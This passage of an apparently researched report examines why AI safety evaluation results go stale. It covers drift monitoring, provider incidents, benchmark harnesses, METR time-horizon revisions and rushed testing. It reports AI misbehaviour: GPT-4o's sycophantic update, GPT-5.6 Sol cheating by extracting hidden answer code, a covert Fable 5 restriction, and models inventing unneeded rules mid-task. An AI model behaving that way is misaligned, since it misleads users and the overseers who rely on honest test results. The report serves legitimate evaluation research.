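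B3IT is harder to use on the newest frontier models. It needs access to the first token the model produces, but some providers hide the reasoning that precedes an answer. The researchers therefore could not monitor two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. The method also depends on a temperature near zero, which Anthropic no longer accepts for Claude 4.7 and later models.

### OpenAI's changing labels

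Replies from OpenAI's older API include a label, system_fingerprint, that indicates when the served model or its setup has changed. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the label perhaps "a few times a year".

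Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They held the prompt, settings and account constant, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common label | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
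| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

In one study, the pinned August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o received a new label about twice a day. In another, log-probability tracking found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025. The studies cover different months, so the snapshot could have become less stable in between, but more likely, most of the labels have little to do with what the model answers.

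OpenAI runs each model on many servers, whose hardware and software settings probably differ. If each setup has its own label, a customer will see the label change between requests as different servers answer. Zhu and Zhang saw eight labels within 37 requests to GPT-4.1, which fits requests going to different servers better than a series of updates. Log-probability tracking averages over 24 hourly replies and so over many servers. Even if many labels appear, the average barely changes as long as the mix of servers stays about the same from day to day.

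Zhu and Zhang also tested whether the label predicts the answers. They sent 100 fixed ranking tasks to GPT-4.1 five times a day on two days and received 19 different labels in a single day. Replies with the same label gave identical rankings 85.4% of the time, and replies with different labels 88.4%. Agreement was also no lower between the two days than within one. DeepSeek's label never changed during the same experiment, yet its rankings matched only 87.9% of the time. (An identical ranking of ten items is a demanding standard, since one swapped pair counts as a disagreement.)

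The label is therefore a poor way to detect changes to a model. Even if Himmelreich had saved it in March 2026, he could have inferred almost nothing about the August 2024 snapshot from a new label. That snapshot's most common label appeared in only 10.2% of replies, so two random replies, one from each of the two months, would have had different labels at least about 90% of the time. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

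### Causes of an alarm and effects on safety

Like a single repeat test, a monitor can show that an endpoint's output has shifted, but not why. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the serving layer affects a model's output. At temperature zero, the replies to 113 prompts were enough to identify the software running a model, the routine it used for one of the main calculations and the type of chip.

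Providers seldom explain the cause of a suspected change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about suspected changes in the summer of 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The host Parasail did confirm to Leshin and colleagues that an alarm in December 2025 coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

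An alarm may also have no bearing on safety. On one endpoint at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. None of the monitoring studies followed up an alarm with a safety test, so nobody knows what share of the 37 changes would have altered a refusal rate. The researchers propose using the cheap monitor to decide when to investigate more thoroughly. That investigation could repeat the original safety evaluation with a same-day control.

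A served model may have changed even when a monitor detects nothing. The letter "x" is harmless, so it doesn't trigger filters for dangerous requests. A monitor sending "x" would probably have missed Anthropic's change to Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch. The estimated rates of change therefore leave out almost all changes to such filters, as well as changes that affect only long conversations or only the provider's chat site.

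A monitor that covered safeguards would have to send requests near the threshold that triggers the filters. A provider can recognize such requests more easily than ordinary traffic, and could then keep its answers to them constant while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the monitor replaces from time to time. If answers to the private prompts changed but answers to the public ones did not, the provider might have tuned the model to the public set.

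## Incident reports: changes that providers later explained

Providers sometimes explain a change after users complain about it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each did in 2025 and Anthropic did again in April 2026. The changes lasted from a few hours to six weeks. The companies' own checks did not stop any of these changes, and users' reports helped expose most of them.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

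OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It revised the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

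Within a week, the name GPT-4o referred first to the old version, then to the new version, and then to the new version with a revised prompt. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, anyone who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update could not tell whether the results still held. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, about one every ten weeks, which is as often as it now replaces its leading model.

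The April update changed the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and trains the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

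OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the release:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI runs these before any user trial, so the update presumably passed.
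- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions in the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision. It says the trial lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The more specific problem was probably that the trial measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to please its users would probably do well on that test, so the result was weak evidence that the update was sound.

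Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), noted that the company's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it began adding evaluations for it to the release process after the rollback. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, hallucination or a model's personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. For some updates, it planned an optional early-testing phase.

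OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. Evaluators would then know when to repeat a test, though not necessarily which snapshot the new result applies to.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers although Anthropic had not intended to change any model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to three overlapping faults in how the company served the models.

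1. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which it had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
2. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or made obvious syntax errors in code.
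3. A day later Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each token, which exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

The third fault's history goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from Claude's options in runs at temperature zero. Claude's token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps of the calculation to 32 bits for speed, so two parts of the software could disagree about which token was the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the mismatch. This exposed another fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on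 the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

This fault could in principle have affected safety. When a model would normally refuse a harmful request, its most likely first token usually begins a refusal. Discarding that token might lead the model to comply, though Anthropic reports no such case.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. In a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said the main Sonnet 4 problem had ended on 4 September. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, 42 days after the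 fault began, and Amazon Bedrock by 18 September.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and tries them on a small group of users first. The company says the evaluations did not show the decline because they were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

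The small share of affected requests would have made the decline hard to detect in any case. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests and lowers the score on those by *d* points, the average score falls by

Δ = *q* × *d*.

Suppose the routing fault lowered scores by 50 points on every request it affected. At 0.8% of requests, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. That is less than the roughly one point by which random variation typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark that a model normally gets 90% right. At 16% of requests, the average would fall by eight points, which is easy to detect, but only by testing the production servers during that hour. At the initial rate, a monitor sending one request an hour had an 82% chance of going a whole day without reaching a wrong server, assuming Anthropic routed each request independently.

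Tests in which a model works through a long task are more exposed, because each task involves many requests. If *n* is the number of requests, again routed independently, the chance that at least one goes to a wrong server is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a task of 50 requests would have a 33% chance of including at least one misrouted request. In practice the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so fewer tasks would have been affected, but each of those would have been affected more. Anthropic found that about 30% of people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one misrouted message. A test of whether Sonnet 4 could carry out a long cyberattack might therefore have understated its ability, even if scores on a test of single questions barely changed.

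The result would also have depended on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's remedies included continuous quality evaluations on its production systems and evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code and two related products. None of the changes affected the API, so an accurate evaluation run over the API could still be misleading about Claude Code.

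On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it told users about the change inside the product. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

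Anthropic shipped the second change on 26 March. It was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

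Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Every change to this prompt, which is part of the serving layer, now triggers a broad set of evaluations on each model.

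Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberate but hidden safeguard against developing rival models. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), it could alter answers to some questions about language-model research without the user's knowledge. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic switched to notifying users when it blocks or redirects a request. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, conceded that hiding the restrictions had been a mistake. Anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research in its first days could have mistaken a restriction for a lack of ability.

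### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users in public on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three occasions in 2025 when altered instructions reached Grok's users there. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a faulty update.

In February, Grok was instructed to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to the news report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, an engineering lead at xAI blamed a rogue employee, and the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

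On 14 May an unauthorized change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this went on for several hours and that users noticed it. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A better test would therefore not have helped. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on who could edit them, and have a team watch for incidents around the clock.

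Less than two months later, xAI had a worse incident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds the bot added a set of outdated instructions. These included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and matching the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Grok went on to praise Hitler, post antisemitic replies and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then experimented with the instructions to identify the harmful lines.

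xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It also described testing each new model twice before release, first alone and then connected to the bot with its system prompt. It did not explain why those tests failed to prevent the incident, but they apply to new versions of the model, and this update changed only the surrounding code.

A different change may have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had revised Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing favors xAI's explanation, since the problem peaked within a day of the code update. But the two sets of instructions could have reinforced each other. Someone outside xAI who read only the published prompt might also have missed instructions that other code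 added later.

The incident affected Grok even after xAI removed the faulty code. On 15 July Willison (2025) relayed xAI's explanation of a problem with its newer model, Grok 4. When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI revised the prompt again. An evaluation of a model that searches the web can therefore go out of date when the web changes, even if the provider changes nothing.

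There was little published safety evidence for these changes to invalidate. Nolan (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card and had given no details of the internal evaluations it claimed to have done.

### Detection times and affected evaluations

The table's last column lists the evaluations whose results each change would most plausibly have made misleading. These entries are inferences from what changed, because none of the companies published safety scores from before and after the changes.

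| Change | What changed | Time in effect | Evaluations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 days | Sycophancy, emotional reliance and responses to delusions, in ChatGPT |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Routing | 42 days | Long agent tasks, mainly on Anthropic's own platform |
| Claude token faults, August 2025 | Server settings and token selection | 3 to 17 days, depending on the model | Coding ability; possibly refusals |
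| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | 34 days | Any test in Claude Code at the default setting |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Handling of past reasoning | 15 days | Agent tasks resumed after a long pause |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 days | Coding ability in Claude Code |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Several hours | Political bias and factual accuracy on X |
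| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions added by other code | 16 hours | Hate speech and resistance to manipulation on X |

People noticed a change sooner when its effects were frequent and public. Grok's posts were visible to anyone on X, so complaints could spread within hours. The GPT-4o update affected private ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI didn't recognize the problem until the third day after the rollout began. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 affected less than 1% of requests at first, and Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation.

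Short incidents can also begin and end between two tests, as could have happened with the brief change in Claude Opus 5 that Vasilyev recorded. A safety result can stop applying for a few days and then apply again. After OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, evaluations of that version again applied to the model ChatGPT users got.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. Providers choose what to explain, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Providers are most likely to publish an account when many people have complained and the company has found a cause. Faults that nobody notices are left out, so a typical fault could take much longer to detect than these cases suggest. Continuous measurements of served models are a better guide to frequency, although they miss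 most changes to safeguards.

Counting complaints would not solve the problem either. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In November 2026, some users claimed that Claude was obstructing their long machine-learning projects. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, Infobae reports. He attributed some of the problems to a tendency in both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make up extra rules during a long task and keep following them when they no longer help. If he is right, those problems came from a persistent flaw in the models, which repeating a test would not reveal as drift.

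Complaints are also a poor way to detect weakened safeguards. People complain when a coding assistant gets worse or a chatbot praises Hitler. Someone who finds that a model now helps with cyberattacks it used to refuse has no reason to report it, and ordinary users would be unlikely to notice.

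## Test methods: how a result can expire while the model stays the same

Even if a provider changes nothing, a result can go out of date when someone finds a better way to run the test, corrects the scoring or discovers faulty questions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes benchmarks meant to track progress toward human-like learning, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

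### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all the games. A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the game's history it can see.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

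| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use max effort. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at max effort in the Standard harness.

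OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

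The Standard score is better for comparing developers, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%.

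### Why "cannot" is weaker than "can"

Let *s*(*m*, *e*) be the score of model *m* under elicitation *e*. What the model can do is its best score over every possible way of eliciting it:

*C*(*m*) = maxₑ *s*(*m*, *e*).

A tester tries only a few values of *e*, so an honest score is normally a lower bound on *C*(*m*). One success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every prompt, tool, harness and budget, including ones not yet invented. A safety argument that relies on a model's inability is therefore at risk from the day of the test, because an untried method might succeed.

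Claude Opus 5 may be an example. It scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, but Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, reports that the same model scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two tests may not have used the same games. Part of the higher score may also be due to the harness rather than the model. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code during the games, it described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This distinction matters less for judging danger than for ranking models, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also give it tools.

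A finding that a model can do something may also turn out to be wrong, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers during training.

### METR's changing estimates

METR, a research organization that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, has revised its results several times for models that had not changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a "50% time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results:

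*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, and the estimate rose to 320 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours (294 minutes), based on METR's data file as accessed in October.

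The estimates for other models changed much more in January. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also switched testing software, which had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with the old software.

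A correction on 3 March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow (METR, 2026). Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks. The formula gives a horizon of 16 hours if the slope, β, is 1, and almost 23 hours if β is 0.8. The slope affects the strongest models' horizons most, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to show where those models start to fail.

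This sensitivity can produce odd results. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. When METR instead left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

METR found that estimates from reasonable alternatives generally fall within its published uncertainty range, which for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours in Metavert's table. A reader who had relied on that range in February, rather than quoting a single number, had little to revise in March.

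The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends mostly on how METR counts cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
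|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheat as a failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved the task if no shortcut had been available. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

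METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. A different rule for cheating would not by itself overturn the conclusion, but a fault in those other benchmarks could weaken it.

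### When a model outgrows a test

None of METR's tasks takes a human more than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as anything METR tested. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test can no longer show how much more the model can do or whether its successor is better.

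FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, now has little room to measure further improvement. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI changed the test between those dates. In May 2026, it warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

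Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. But the correction can explain only part of the rise since launch. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems is two or three correct answers. Even if the best model of July 2025 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 43, or 35%.

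Tests closer to safety are also reaching their limits. Willison lists scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A more dangerous successor could not score higher than Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a suite that measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra solved nearly the whole suite, so they could place its horizon only between eight minutes and an hour.

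A test of harmful behavior can also stop distinguishing between models when scores reach 0%, as Astra's did on OpenAI's test of unauthorized actions. If a model commits no violations in *n* independent cases, its true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 cases. A successor with a lower true rate would also score 0%.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI has given up on two coding benchmarks because of faults in the tests. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to fix a bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. For example, one hidden test required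 a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned.

Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of that model's failures could have come from flawed problems rather than a lack of ability. But OpenAI also found an error that raises scores. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because the two errors push scores in opposite directions by unknown amounts, no simple adjustment can correct an old score.

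In February OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The company's automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks, and its human reviewers flagged 249.

The best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some hidden tests accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

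### Which results bear on safety

Only some of these tests are safety evaluations in the strict sense. Most measure general ability, and developers and outside evaluators use the results as evidence about how dangerous a model is.

| Test | Kind | Use in safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of unauthorized actions | Safety evaluation | Measures a harmful tendency directly |
| ExploitBench | Safety evaluation, when used to judge the danger of cyberattacks | Measures a potentially dangerous skill |
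| METR's time horizon | Capability test | Helps METR judge whether a model could automate AI research |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Capability tests | Help OpenAI track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework |
| FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 | Capability tests | At most, background evidence of general ability |

A safety decision can still be right after a capability test is withdrawn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and such a decision can draw on several tests. It becomes harder to defend when several of those tests have the same fault. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

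### What an evaluator can record

Some faults are easy to correct if the evaluator has kept the models' answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections made on 23 January 2026. The grader was at fault for one problem, so Epoch regraded the models' stored answers. The other problem was misstated, so the stored answers were no use and Epoch had to rerun it on every model that had scored over 10%.

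A later reader has the best chance of re-scoring a result if the evaluator records:

- the exact snapshot, host and date, with the reasoning effort, token limit and tools;
- the versions of the tasks, harness and grader, including how the harness handled earlier messages (Epoch lists even the versions of the mathematics software that models could use);
- every answer and the full transcript of each run;
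- a separate score for each task, so that others can drop the faulty ones;
- the runs that the evaluator treated as cheating, the rule it applied, and the totals under other rules.

METR publishes its data and analysis code, and ARC Prize now labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with its harness. Such detail is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to check it against.

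Publishing full transcripts can reveal a test's questions, which may then end up in training data. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the transcripts to a trusted third party instead. Even with complete records, the evaluator has to run the model again to find out how it would have done with a better harness or a corrected question. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

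## Evaluation timelines: whether assessments finish before the next model

Outside testers of frontier models usually have to work to the developer's launch date. In 2025 and 2026, several had only a week or two with a model, but most of their reports came out by release day or within a month after it, while the model was still its developer's newest. Slower research fell much further behind new releases. A randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory finished its experiments in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 at least twice.

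### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and testing groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. Testers had six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be more cautious with stronger models, not less. OpenAI released o3, the next model due, five days after the report.

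The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to a demanding misuse test, in which testers fine-tune a model on specialized data to see how much it could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's o3-mini safety report gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints still in development instead of the released version.

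OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI added that it follows best practice and documents what it does, and that no standard requires tests such as fine-tuning.

Automation reasonably answers part of the complaint, since software can grade thousands of replies overnight. It helps less with fine-tuning, which needs custom datasets and outside experts. Outsiders also could not check that a checkpoint was nearly identical to the released model. But OpenAI could hardly return to six months of testing while it is replacing its leading model more than twice in that time.

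### When testers got access and when they reported

Published dates partly support the anonymous testers' accounts. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects similar testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about a week.

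The table compares these periods with the dates of the evaluators' reports. Most of METR's dates come from its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists its evaluations. Most of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dates come from the institute's blog, and the date of its GPT-5.5 report comes from Digital Today. A dash means the table gives no access date.

| Model | Evaluator | Access or testing | Report | Release | Report came |
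|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | One week before release | 27 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | Same day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About one week | 4 Apr 2025 | 24 Feb 2025 | 39 days after |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | From 4 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | Pre-release snapshot | 26 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 2 days after |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 Apr 2026 | In OpenAI's system card | 23 Apr 2026 | With the card |
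| GPT-5.5 | AISI | – | 30 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 7 days after |
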